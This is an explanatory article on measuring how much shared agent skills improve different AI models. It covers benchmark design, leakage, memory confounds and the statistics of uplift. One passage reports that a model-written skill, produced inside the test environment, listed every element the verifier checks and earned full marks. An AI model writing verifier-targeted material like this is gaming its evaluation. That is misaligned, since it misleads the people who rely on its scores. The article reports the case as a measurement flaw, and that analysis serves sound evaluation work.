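# Measuring how much a shared skill improves the AI models that use it

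## What is a shared skill, and what does its uplift mean?

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can open while it works. For example, one skill explains how to fill in a PDF form, and another describes the statistical method that US government hydrologists use to estimate flood risk. Because a skill is only a set of files, people can copy it from one AI model to another, and a popular skill ends up being used with models from many companies. A model's uplift from a skill is its score with the skill minus its score without it. The same skill may help one model pass far more tasks and make another do slightly worse.

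### The folder and how an agent loads it

A skill needs only one file, a text file named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires the file to open with a short header that names the skill and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what it does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any layout the author likes. The author can also add scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to consult, and templates or data files.

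In *SkillsBench*, a benchmark built to measure skills, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied 767,430 public skills and found that 60% contained only a SKILL.md file. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the typical skill is a page or two of advice.

An agent does not read all of this at the start. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) walks through the loading with a skill for PDF files:

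1. When a session begins, the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens apiece.
2. If a user asks for help with a PDF, the model can decide that the skill is relevant and open the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
3. SKILL.md mentions a second file, on filling in forms. The model opens that file only if the job involves a form. The folder also holds a Python script that lists a PDF's form fields, and the agent can run it without reading the code.

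This staged loading lets an agent keep dozens of skills available with little overhead. It also means an installed skill may have no effect, because the model may never open it.

### Model, harness, agent and verifier

A language model takes in text and produces text. To edit a file or run a script, it needs a program around it, called a harness, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with models from many developers. An agent is the model and the harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests both. A configuration is one model running in one harness.

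The harness matters for skills because it decides what the model sees. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* lets whoever builds the harness choose which folders to search, where to show the model its list of skills, and whether to pass on the whole SKILL.md or remove the header. A harness that trims long conversations can delete a skill's instructions partway through a task, and the agent then continues without them and without any visible error. *@skills* (2026), a survey of how developers distribute skills, counted 54 different directories in which agents look for the same kind of file.

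The last piece is the verifier, a program that checks the agent's result and returns a pass, a fail or a score. It should check what the agent did rather than what the agent reported. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the verifier checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Prompts, documents, tools and fine-tuning

Skills overlap with most older ways of improving a model's work on a task. A user types a prompt for one conversation, while a skill is saved on disk and can be used again in later ones. Retrieved documents give the model facts, while a skill mostly gives it a procedure. A tool lets the agent do something new, such as query a company's database, and a skill can explain how to query it sensibly. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) makes similar distinctions.

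The boundaries between skills, tools and prompts are not sharp. A skill's scripts work much as tools do, and once the model has opened SKILL.md, the instructions are more text in its context, like a long prompt. Fine-tuning is clearly different because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so its effects stay inside that one model. A skill doesn't change the weights, so a user can give it to a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

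The flood-risk skill in SkillsBench, a page of procedure, raised agents' pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. The task asks the agent to use streamflow records to find stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The skill specified Log-Pearson Type III, the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, and included the function calls to fit it.

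### From a Minecraft library to two million skills

The idea of a skill library predates the format. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that played the video game Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4. Whenever the agent wrote a program that worked, it saved the program under a description, and for each new task it looked up the five most relevant programs. These skills were code rather than written advice, but the agent improved without any change to the model.

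Wang and colleagues also ran an early test of sharing. They gave Voyager's library to a different agent, AutoGPT, which they had rebuilt on GPT-4. Each agent attempted four unfamiliar tasks three times, with and without the library. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts without the library and 4 of 12 with it. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 without the library and all 12 with it, and the library also made it faster. Twelve attempts is a tiny sample, but the library raised AutoGPT's success rate by 33 percentage points and Voyager's by 8, although both agents ran on the same model.

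Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*) and published the format as an open standard two months later. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", which helps to explain why harnesses handle skills so differently. The format still spread quickly, and by April 2026 Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that read it, including Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

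The number of public skills grew even faster, though nobody has a reliable count. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026 and 2,014,000 by that spring. They removed duplicates within each source but not across sources, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. Marketplaces supplied 88% of the total, and some of them mainly index GitHub. *Context Matters*, a security study from March 2026, merged several marketplaces and found 238,180 unique skills, although it drew on fewer sources at an earlier date.

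Counts from a single directory avoid double counting between sources. *Agent Skills* (2026), an academic study that shares the format's name, found 40,285 skills on the site skills.sh on 5 February 2026. In late September the same site, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, showed 1,522,971. So the growth is real, but "two million skills" is a count of listings, and the number of distinct skills is probably much lower.

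### Uplift

Agent Skills' *evaluating skills*, the project's advice to authors, recommends running each test case twice, once with the skill and once without. Uplift is the difference between the two scores. For a skill *s*, a model *m*, a harness *h* and a set of tasks *T*:

$$U(s, m, h, T) = \text{pass rate with } s - \text{pass rate without } s$$

The model, harness and tasks must be the same in both runs.

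Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with and without a hypothetical skill for cleaning up spreadsheets. It passes tasks 1 to 4 without the skill, and tasks 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 with it. Its score rises from 40% to 60%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. This is a net figure, because the agent passes three new tasks but now fails task 4, so a user who cares about that task is worse off.

The same skill can have a different uplift if the model, harness or tasks change. A stronger model might pass eight of the ten tasks both with and without the skill, for an uplift of zero. The first model would also have an uplift of about zero in a harness that never shows it the skill. And on ten easy tasks that the agent already passes, no skill could have a positive uplift, however good its advice. (Normalised gain, which divides uplift by the room left for improvement, deals with part of this problem.) A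 statement such as "this skill adds 15 points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, harness and tasks.

Real measurements behave like the invented ones. Li and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses each, with the same 87 tasks and the same skills, which people had chosen for each task:

| Model | Harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
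| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | +19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | +15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 |

(Li and colleagues computed uplift before rounding, hence the odd tenth of a point.)

Each model gained more in its own developer's harness, but not always for the same reason. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scores nearly the same in both harnesses, but with skills it scores higher in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scores nearly the same in both harnesses with skills, and its uplift is smaller in OpenHands because it scores higher there without them. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands has the highest score in the table, though its uplift alone would suggest that OpenHands makes poor use of skills with that model.

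A skill's effect also depends on what the agent would have done without it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of skills for software engineering, describes a skill's usefulness as "a marginal effect relative to the default behaviour" of a configuration. In its experiments, skills helped when they supplied a step the agent would otherwise have skipped. They did harm when a ready-made template overrode the task's requirements.

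### The skill-by-recipient table

If an uplift belongs to a combination, a grid is the natural way to record the uplifts of shared skills. Each row is a skill, and each column is a recipient model, meaning a model that receives the skill. The numbers here are invented and assume the same harness throughout and ten tasks per skill. The top left cell is the spreadsheet example.

| Skill | Model A | Model B | Model C |
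|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheet clean-up | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| PDF forms | +10 | +30 | +10 |
| Flood statistics | +50 | +40 | 0 |

Each row of the grid shows how well one skill works across models. The spreadsheet skill's average uplift across the three models is about +3, but none of them has an uplift close to that. Comparing skills within a column is riskier, because each skill here is tested on its own ten tasks. The flood skill may help Model A more than the PDF skill does because its advice is better, or because its tasks left more room for improvement. Results from a second harness would need a separate grid.

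*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (May 2026) tested two skills for spreadsheet tasks, both written by GPT-5.4-mini, on six recipient models each. The first skill, drawn from a strong model's attempts, raised all six models' scores, by between 1.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 9.5 points (Qwen3.5-35B). The second, drawn from a weaker model's attempts, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

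Uplift can also change sign within a row on a single task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared nine configurations on 87 tasks, and on 32 of those tasks the same skills raised the pass rate in one configuration and lowered it in another. In one failed run with the skills, the agent attempted an integer program, a demanding optimisation method, got the formula wrong, and spent its remaining time on repairs. A run without the skills had passed with a simpler search. GPT, given the same skills in the same harness, passed all three of its runs. Some of the 32 reversals are presumably due to chance, because there were so few runs per task.

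A column that someone has already measured seems a fair guide to where skills will help another model. *SkillEval* (2026) used the results of SkillsBench's 18 configurations to test how often two configurations agree on which of two tasks gains more from its skills. Agreement exceeded 70% for 103 of the 153 possible pairs of configurations, where chance would give about 50%. The worst pair agreed only 38.5% of the time, and the comparison left out tasks whose uplifts were close together, which probably raised the agreement rates. A measured column is a much weaker guide to how much skills will help another model, since average uplift ranged from +4.1 to +25.7 points across the 18 configurations.

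## How is a with-and-without test run on fixed tasks?

An uplift figure is trustworthy only if the two runs differ in nothing but the skill, which is difficult to achieve. An earthquake task, one of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, shows how the method works and how it can mislead.

### One task from start to finish

The task is to find the earthquake inside the Pacific plate that struck furthest from the plate's boundary. *earthquake plate calculation* reproduces the instruction, which tells the agent to use the map projections in GeoPandas, a Python library for geographic data. The agent must save a file with the earthquake's ID, place, time, magnitude, coordinates and distance from the boundary. Li and colleagues require a person to write every instruction, because they think model-written ones would share the biases of the models being tested.

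BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the notes for the benchmark's June 2026 release, gives the layout of a task folder:

- `task.md` contains the instruction and the settings.
- `environment/` contains the recipe for building the test computer, along with the skills folder.
- `oracle/` contains a reference solution, a script that works out the correct answer. It has to pass every check before the benchmark accepts the task, and the agent never sees it.
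- `verifier/` contains the checks.

The skill for this task, *Geospatial Analysis with GeoPandas*, explains how to choose a suitable projection when calculating distances. One run goes as follows:

1. The test software builds a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.
2. In the with-skill condition, the container includes the skills folder, and the harness shows the agent each skill's name and description in the usual way. In the no-skill condition, the folder is absent. The instruction is identical.
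3. The agent works until it submits an answer.
4. The verifier applies eight checks to the answer file. The agent must pass all eight, so seven out of eight counts as a failure.
5. The software deletes the container, so that no files survive into the next run.

Each configuration attempts every task three times in each condition. The developers set the models' temperature to 0 to make their choices as repeatable as possible, but an agent can still pass a task on one run and fail it on another. In each condition, a task's score is the average of its three runs, and the configuration's pass rate is the average of all 87 task scores. With 18 configurations, the full experiment takes 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 runs.

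On the earthquake task, the pass rate across all configurations was 3.7% without the skill (2 of 54 runs) and 68.5% with it (37 of 54), an uplift of 65 percentage points.

### Keeping the answer out of the skill

That uplift is interesting only if the skill teaches something reusable. If the skill contained the earthquake's ID and the correct distance, any model that could open a file and copy from it would pass, but the skill would be useless for any other earthquake question. Every configuration's uplift would then equal 100 minus its score without the skill, so the weakest models would appear to benefit most from good advice.

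This is leakage, and Li and colleagues have three main rules against it:

- Authors must take skills from public repositories or from their own earlier expertise. They can't write a skill for the benchmark task.
- A skill can't contain the task's filenames, paths, identifiers or constants, the exact commands that solve it, or the expected output.
- The instruction can't name a skill. The agent has to notice from the descriptions that one is relevant.

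An AI agent checks each submission for forbidden content, and then a human maintainer spends at least half an hour reviewing it. Of 400 submissions, 87 made it into the benchmark. Tasks were also rejected for reasons besides forbidden content, including skills that made no measurable difference.

The independence rule is the hardest to enforce. The earthquake skill's description recommends it for "working with plate boundaries and earthquake data", which is suspiciously close to the task. This wording doesn't give away the answer, but it makes the skill unusually easy to find. After studying the ten tasks with the largest uplifts, Li and colleagues recommended, among other things, that skill authors write a description "so task-specific that the agent matches it on the first scan".

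Their own experiments include a clear case of leakage. In a side experiment, models wrote their own skills, and a fresh session then attempted each task with them. For one web-app repair task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its skill inside the test environment. The skill named the app's faulty components, listed every page element that the verifier checks, and gave an order for the fixes. The agent got full marks with this skill and zero with the human-chosen one, which contained only general guidance and measurement tools. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model gave better guidance than the human expert.

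Leakage is different from contamination, where a model has already seen the task during training. *SkillRevise* (2026), which presents a method for improving skills using records of earlier runs, draws this distinction in its audit. Leakage tends to inflate uplift because a leaked answer raises only the score with the skill, while contamination tends to reduce it because the model may already do well without the skill.

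### When only the skill contains the grading rule

A skill can pass a leakage check and still give an agent information that the instruction should have included. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared SkillsBench's instructions, reference solutions, verifiers and skills, and found this problem in three tasks, including the earthquake task.

Its verifier accepts only distances within 0.01 km of the reference value, 3,878.27 km. The reference solution uses a particular map projection, EPSG:4087. The skill specifies that projection, but the instruction just tells the agent to use GeoPandas projections. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways and ran the official verifier on each answer:

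| Method | Distance (km) | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Great-circle distance on a sphere | 3,552.98 | Fail |
| Web Mercator projection | 4,152.56 | Fail |
| EPSG:4087 projection | 3,878.27 | Pass |

All three methods pick out the same earthquake. The great-circle distance is arguably the best answer, because EPSG:4087 exaggerates east–west distances at places away from the equator. An agent without the skill could understand the geography and still fail the task.

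This probably explains a failure that Li and colleagues describe, in which an agent found the right earthquake and passed seven checks but reported a wrong distance of 3,562 km. The agent used the great-circle formula, and its answer is only 9 km from the great-circle figure in the table, so the choice of method accounts for nearly all of the error. Li and colleagues instead blame an incorrect boundary coordinate.

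The second task asks for a spreadsheet with formulas, but its verifier reads only the results saved in the file. Zhang and Long made two versions of one workbook with identical formulas. The version with saved results passed all six tests. The version without them passed three, although Excel would have calculated the missing values when it opened the file. The skill's advice to recalculate and save is sensible, but with this verifier, passing all the tests depends on it.

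The third is the flood-risk task from the previous section, where the instruction never defines a flood. Li and colleagues attribute the uplift to a statistical distribution that the skill specifies. Zhang and Long, working from the source files, report that the skill defines a flood using the National Weather Service's "minor flood stage". If they are right, the earlier explanation is wrong, and much of the benefit may come from the model learning which definition the verifier uses.

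These three tasks account for 17% of the total uplift in the public runs that Zhang and Long analysed. Without them, average uplift falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills may still help on those tasks beyond supplying the missing rules, since they also contain general guidance. To separate the two effects, someone would have to add the missing rules to the instructions and run both conditions again. Zhang and Long wrote the new instructions but did not run agents on them. They also did not audit every task, and two with even larger uplifts still need checking.

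### What SkillBuffBench adds

SkillsBench is good at comparing the same agent with and without skills, but less good at separating the effect of the model from that of the harness, because it ran 15 of its 18 configurations in OpenHands and tested only three models in more than one harness. Dong, Wei and colleagues (November 2026) propose a benchmark, *SkillBuffBench*, that would run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in each of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley). They will compare harnesses only on the same model, and models only in the same harness.

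Harnesses come with different built-in tools, so each task also lists the permitted tools and their versions, and every harness must offer an equivalent set. If only one harness has a certain tool, the testers turn it off. Otherwise, an agent that already has a good tool for a job may not need a skill that explains how to do it by hand, and its harness would seem to make poor use of skills. Using equivalent tools makes the comparison fairer but less like everyday use, where people choose a harness partly for its tools.

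Every condition has the same limits on tokens, elapsed time and rounds (cycles in which the model decides what to do and then acts). The tokens an agent uses to read a skill therefore count toward its limit. That seems right, because a user's agent would also use tokens to read the skill.

There are three skill conditions: no skill, a skill that a person has chosen for the task, and a library from which the agent must choose for itself. Each runs with memory off and with memory on. The current suite has four tasks, two from materials science and two from biology, with three repeats of each. For one model, that makes:

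$$4 \text{ harnesses} \times 3 \text{ skill conditions} \times 2 \text{ memory modes} \times 4 \text{ tasks} \times 3 \text{ repeats} = 288 \text{ runs}$$

Testing all 11 models takes 3,168 runs in total, half of them with memory off. This is a lot of computing for very few tasks. The score for each combination of model, harness, skill condition and memory mode comes from only 12 runs.

The verifiers give partial credit, which gets a little more information out of each run. In one task, the agent must identify a crystal from an X-ray pattern and work out the dimensions of its unit cell, the crystal's repeating block. The score is

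$$y = G\,(0.25\,s_R + 0.25\,s_\chi + 0.5\,s_{\text{cell}})$$

where $s_R$ and $s_\chi$ measure how well the agent's model fits the pattern, and $s_{\text{cell}}$ measures how close the dimensions are to the reference values. $G$ is 1 if the agent has identified the right crystal and supplied the required files, and 0 otherwise. An agent with perfect dimensions but mediocre fits, say $s_R = 0.6$ and $s_\chi = 0.5$, would score about 0.78. If it had chosen the wrong crystal, it would score zero however well the model fitted.

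The design is weaker than SkillsBench in one respect. The expert who contributes a task also contributes its skill, and several of the skills will remain private. Dong and colleagues ban leakage in much the same terms as SkillsBench, but outsiders won't be able to check the skills as Zhang and Long did. The paper also has a potential conflict of interest, because its corresponding author works for BraneMatrix, which develops Ginkley.

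The November paper contains no results, and no later version had appeared by early December 2026.

### Why memory spoils the no-skill condition

Many harnesses carry information from one session to the next. Claude Code and Codex read instruction files at the start of every session, and Claude Code also keeps notes that the agent writes for itself.

Suppose an agent passes the earthquake task with the skill and writes itself a note to "use EPSG:4087 for plate distances". The tester then removes the skill for the no-skill run but leaves the agent's notes in place. The agent passes again because it reads the note, which contains the most useful line from the skill.

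In a hypothetical test, a skill raises an agent from 0 to 3 passes in three runs, an uplift of 100 percentage points. If notes from the with-skill runs help the no-skill agent pass twice, the measured uplift is only 33 points. If the no-skill runs come first, the with-skill agent can learn from the earlier failures, and any resulting improvement is wrongly attributed to the skill.

Also, if the second run can read what the agent learned in the first, the three runs are no longer independent measurements of the same thing.

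Dong and colleagues use memory-off runs for their main results. Each run starts with a new session, a new working folder and an empty memory, and shares no history or cache with any other run. The testers save the agent's output and logs but never feed them into a later run. A fresh container alone might not be enough, since a harness could store memory outside it.

The memory-on runs matter because people often use agents that remember earlier work, and a skill may add little for an agent that has already done a similar job successfully. Comparing runs with memory on and off would show how much the skill and the memory overlap.

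### What to hold fixed

The table below lists the variables that Dong and colleagues control and some that caused problems in SkillsBench. Some rows matter most when comparing the two conditions, and others when comparing models or harnesses.

| Hold fixed | False conclusion if it varies | Real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The skill improved the agent | A newer model or more reasoning |
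| Harness and its version | One model uses skills better than another | A difference between harnesses |
| Tools and their versions | Skills add little in this harness | Built-in tools that already do the job |
| Instruction | The skill taught a useful procedure | Extra information in the prompt |
| Input data and starting files | The skill made the task solvable | Easier data |
| Verifier and pass rule | The skill raised performance | More lenient grading |
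| Limits on tokens, time and rounds | The skill improved the agent's method | More chances to try |
| Network access | The skill supplied the missing knowledge | An answer from the internet |
| Memory and leftover files | The skill adds nothing | Notes from an earlier with-skill run |
| Other installed skills | The skill adds little | Another skill that covers the same ground |
| Treatment of timeouts and crashes | The skill does no harm | Slow with-skill runs that the tester discarded |

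Several of these have gone wrong. When Li and colleagues tested the skills that models wrote for themselves, they ran Claude Code at a higher reasoning effort than in the no-skill runs. They also changed one task's verifier ten days after those runs so that it accepted a second interpretation of the units. Some of the earlier zeros on that task were therefore caused by the verifier.

The pass rule can differ even when the verifier is the same. EvalScope's guide to running SkillsBench, which describes a version for a separate testing framework, counts any score above zero as a success. In SkillsBench's own results, 31.3% of runs without skills and 47.7% of runs with them earned full marks, and a further 5.4% and 4.7% earned partial marks. Uplift is similar under either rule, at 16.4 points if only full marks count and 15.7 if partial marks count too. But comparing a no-skill score under EvalScope's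 rule with a with-skill score under the full-marks rule would give an uplift of only 11.0 points.

The test also needs a rule for scoring timeouts. BenchFlow leaves them out of its official scores, while Zhang and Long count them as failures, reasoning that an agent that runs out of time has not solved the task. Switching between these rules changed the uplift by more than 5 points on 20 tasks. Overall, timeouts were about equally common with and without skills, so the choice affects individual tasks more than the average.

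Runs labeled "no skill" need checking because the agent may still have access to skills. OpenHands has 48 built-in skills, and Zhang and Long report that these appeared in four of the six no-skill runs whose opening prompts the maintainers extracted. Those four runs lacked only a skill for the particular task. In a separate review of 2,333 runs, the maintainers flagged 58 because skills had loaded abnormally or had reached an agent that was supposed to have none.

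## How many tasks does a reliable estimate need?

The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. A few dozen are usually enough to detect a skill that adds 20 percentage points, but detecting a 2-point improvement can take thousands. SkillsBench has 87. Small effects are hard to detect even when everything else is held fixed, because results still vary from run to run and the tasks are only a sample of the work people will use the skill for.

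### Pairing, and the limits of repeated runs

Suppose an agent passes an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and a skill raises both rates by 10 percentage points. A tester who ran the easy task without the skill and the hard one with it would see a drop from 80% to 30%. If the tester instead ran both tasks with and without the skill and compared the results for each task, both would show a 10-point gain, because each task is equally difficult in both conditions.

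In general, across tasks,

$$\text{Var}(\text{with} - \text{without}) = \text{Var}(\text{with}) + \text{Var}(\text{without}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{with}, \text{without})$$

Tasks that are hard without a skill tend to be hard with it too, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the estimate's variance without adding runs.

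Two kinds of noise remain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that works equally well for one agent with and without a skill. For *n* tasks and *K* runs per task in each condition, the standard error of the uplift is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the skill's true effect varies from task to task, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ measure how much the results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise, but adding runs per task reduces only the second. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

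The first few repeat runs of each task still make the estimate more reliable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise is typically larger than question noise when each model answers each question once. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison with one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 2–4 points.

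But Wang's models tend to find the same questions hard, whereas a skill can greatly improve results on one task and do nothing for the next. The ten SkillsBench tasks that gained most improved by 67 points on average, while 13 of the 87 got worse. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 30 SkillsBench tasks five times in each condition. GPT-5.5 gained 36.0 points, with a 95% interval from 20.7 to 52.0. Given its pass rates, chance differences between runs can explain at most slightly less than half of the variance behind that interval. The rest must come from differences between tasks, which more runs of the same 30 tasks would not remove.

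Wang points out one exception. Someone who cares only about the exact tasks in the test can ignore task variance. A company that runs the same five reports every month might care only about those reports, but people who use a benchmark usually care about other tasks too.

### The paired bootstrap over tasks

The bootstrap estimates how much the uplift would have changed with a different sample of tasks. Dong and colleagues plan to use this version:

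1. For each task, average the repeated runs in each condition and subtract. This leaves one difference per task.
2. Draw a new set of the same size from these tasks, at random and with replacement. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each task brings both of its scores, which preserves the pairing.
3. Calculate the average difference for the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

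The procedure reuses existing scores, so it needs no more agent runs. The invented spreadsheet skill from earlier won three tasks out of ten and lost one, so its uplift is +20 points, with a bootstrap interval from −20 to +60. A real test with more tasks gives a narrower interval. *Group of Skills* (2026), which presents a method for retrieving skills from a library, reports a gain of 14.1 points over using no skills on 87 SkillsBench tasks, with an interval from 6.9 to 21.6.

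The width of the interval depends on what the tester resamples. Xu and Wu's experiment has 1,800 runs, but they resample the 30 tasks, because runs of the same task resemble each other and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Tasks can also come in groups. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) has 947 paired cases that test only 58 skills, so as a check it also resamples whole skills. This gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.24 for the average gain, which is consistent with the interval from individual cases. Ignoring the groups did little harm there, but Miller found a reading test where it made the standard error three times too small.

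The bootstrap is unreliable with very few tasks. SkillBuffBench currently has four, which allow only 35 distinct resamples, so the 10,000 draws repeat the same 35 averages. If all four differences have the same sign, every average has that sign too, and the interval excludes zero however small the differences are. Even with a useless skill, this has a 1 in 8 chance of happening if each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

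### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is simpler and applies to pass/fail results. It uses only the tasks whose result differs between the two conditions. If the skill has no effect, each of these tasks is as likely to change from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the skill has no effect.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested model-written skills on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations, for 504 task–model pairs. With one version of the skills, 20 pairs changed from fail to pass and 19 changed from pass to fail. This is the most even split possible for 39 pairs, so a test against equal chances in each direction gives p = 1.0. The split would have had to be at least 27 to 12 for p to fall below 0.05.

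Huang notes that the study could have missed effects of 1 to 3 points, so this result does not prove that the skills have no effect. The 504 pairs are also not fully independent, since nine models attempted each task. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), which tests a system called SpecHarness on SkillsBench, avoids this dependence by running a separate McNemar test on the 87 tasks for each of seven models.

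The test needs a single pass or fail for each condition, so Huang took the majority result of three runs. This lost little information because all three runs agreed 93.4% of the time, but it would lose more with less consistent agents. The test also doesn't measure the size of the uplift, so it works best alongside a bootstrap interval. It needs enough flips to produce a small p-value. Five flips in the same direction give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. The spreadsheet skill, with three wins and one loss, gets p = 0.63.

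### A sample-size illustration

Suppose the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, or 35 points. This is an assumption for illustration, though the *Group of Skills* interval implies almost exactly that figure. With 87 tasks, the 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{87}} \approx \pm 0.07$$

or about plus or minus 7 points. A measured uplift of 5 points would therefore be compatible with a slightly harmful skill or with a 12-point gain.

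To plan a test, the tester also has to choose its power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed for a true uplift of $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.35^2}{\delta^2}$$

| True uplift (points) | Tasks needed |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | about 24 |
| 10 | about 96 |
| 5 | about 385 |
| 2 | about 2,400 |

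Detecting an uplift half as large requires four times as many tasks. At three runs per condition, 2,400 tasks would take 14,400 runs for a single configuration, more than the 9,396 that SkillsBench used for all 18 of its configurations. More runs per condition could reduce the standard deviation, but even at 0.25, detecting a 2-point uplift would need about 1,200 tasks.

Small tests are therefore better at showing that a skill helps than at choosing between two versions of it. Xu and Wu's 30 tasks were plenty to detect GPT-5.5's 36-point gain. But when they compared different ways of writing the same skill, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 16 points, depending on the comparison. Adding a worked example raised the pass rate by 0.7 points for one model and 1.3 for the other. Either figure could easily be noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether worked examples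 are slightly useful.

### What seven pairs can show

Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, ran a much smaller test. Agents had to turn website designs into working code, with and without a skill written by experienced front-end engineers. Three language models graded how well each agent had worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The test covered three tasks and three harnesses, each running its own developer's model, for a total of seven paired runs:

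| Harness | Pairs | Without skill | With skill | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 2 | 2.06 | 2.93 | +0.87 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3.23 | 3.38 | +0.15 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2.78 | 2.83 | +0.05 |
| All | 7 | | | +0.33 |

There are too few data to conclude that Codex benefits most from skills. Codex has only two pairs, which supply about three-quarters of the total gain, so one unusual run could change the overall result. The seven pairs also cover only three tasks, so they are not seven independent observations. Even if the skill had helped on all three tasks, a coin-toss test on the tasks would give p = 0.25. Gupta and Chandwani call their test underpowered and treat its results as directional.

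The test is still useful for finding out what can go wrong. Only two of the seven runs without the skill produced something the agent could deploy, compared with 78 of 96 in the benchmark's wider set of design runs. Those runs covered many more tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to justify a proper test. A proper test should also use different scoring. The graders' criteria follow the workflow the skill prescribes, so an agent can gain points by following the skill even if its website is no better, and adding more tasks would not fix that.

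### Several recipients on the same tasks

When several models attempt the same tasks, a tester could analyse each model separately, but a mixed-effects model can use all the results at once. One suitable form is

$$y = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_m c + t_i + u_i c + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the score of recipient *m* on task *i*, and *c* is 1 with the skill and 0 without it. The term $\alpha_m$ is the recipient's general ability, and $\beta_m$ is its uplift. The model treats the tasks as a random sample: $t_i$ is how easy task *i* is, and $u_i$ is how much more or less than average the skill helps on it. The remaining noise is $\varepsilon$.

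This model improves on separate tests because it can check directly whether uplift differs between recipients and can handle missing runs. If it includes $u_i$, it also avoids treating the 1,566 results from 87 tasks and 18 recipients as independent. Huang's model adjusts for task difficulty but has no such term, which would tend to make its p-values too small. They were still far from significant (0.396 or higher), so the conclusion holds.

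Leaving out task difficulty has the opposite effect and makes an estimate look less precise than it is. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first fitted a statistical model that grouped questions by subject but ignored the individual questions. The standard error for comparing two language models was 0.0157. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 0.0130, almost the same as in a simple paired test.

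### Picking the winner afterwards

Suppose a team tests 20 useless skills, each on its own 87 tasks, with the same standard deviation of 0.35. On average, the best of them will show an uplift of about 7 points by luck. There is also a 64% chance that at least one skill will appear significantly helpful or harmful.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* tested 98 skills on ten tasks each and found four significantly helpful and two significantly harmful. If none of the 98 had any effect, a 5% significance level would still produce up to about five such results. Some of the six effects are probably real. The most helpful skill, for a configuration library called Viper, raised scores in all four tested configurations and on nine of its ten tasks. Without the skill, half of the runs never used the expected library. But its measured gain of 17.7 points is probably somewhat inflated, because the study singled it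 out for having the largest gain.

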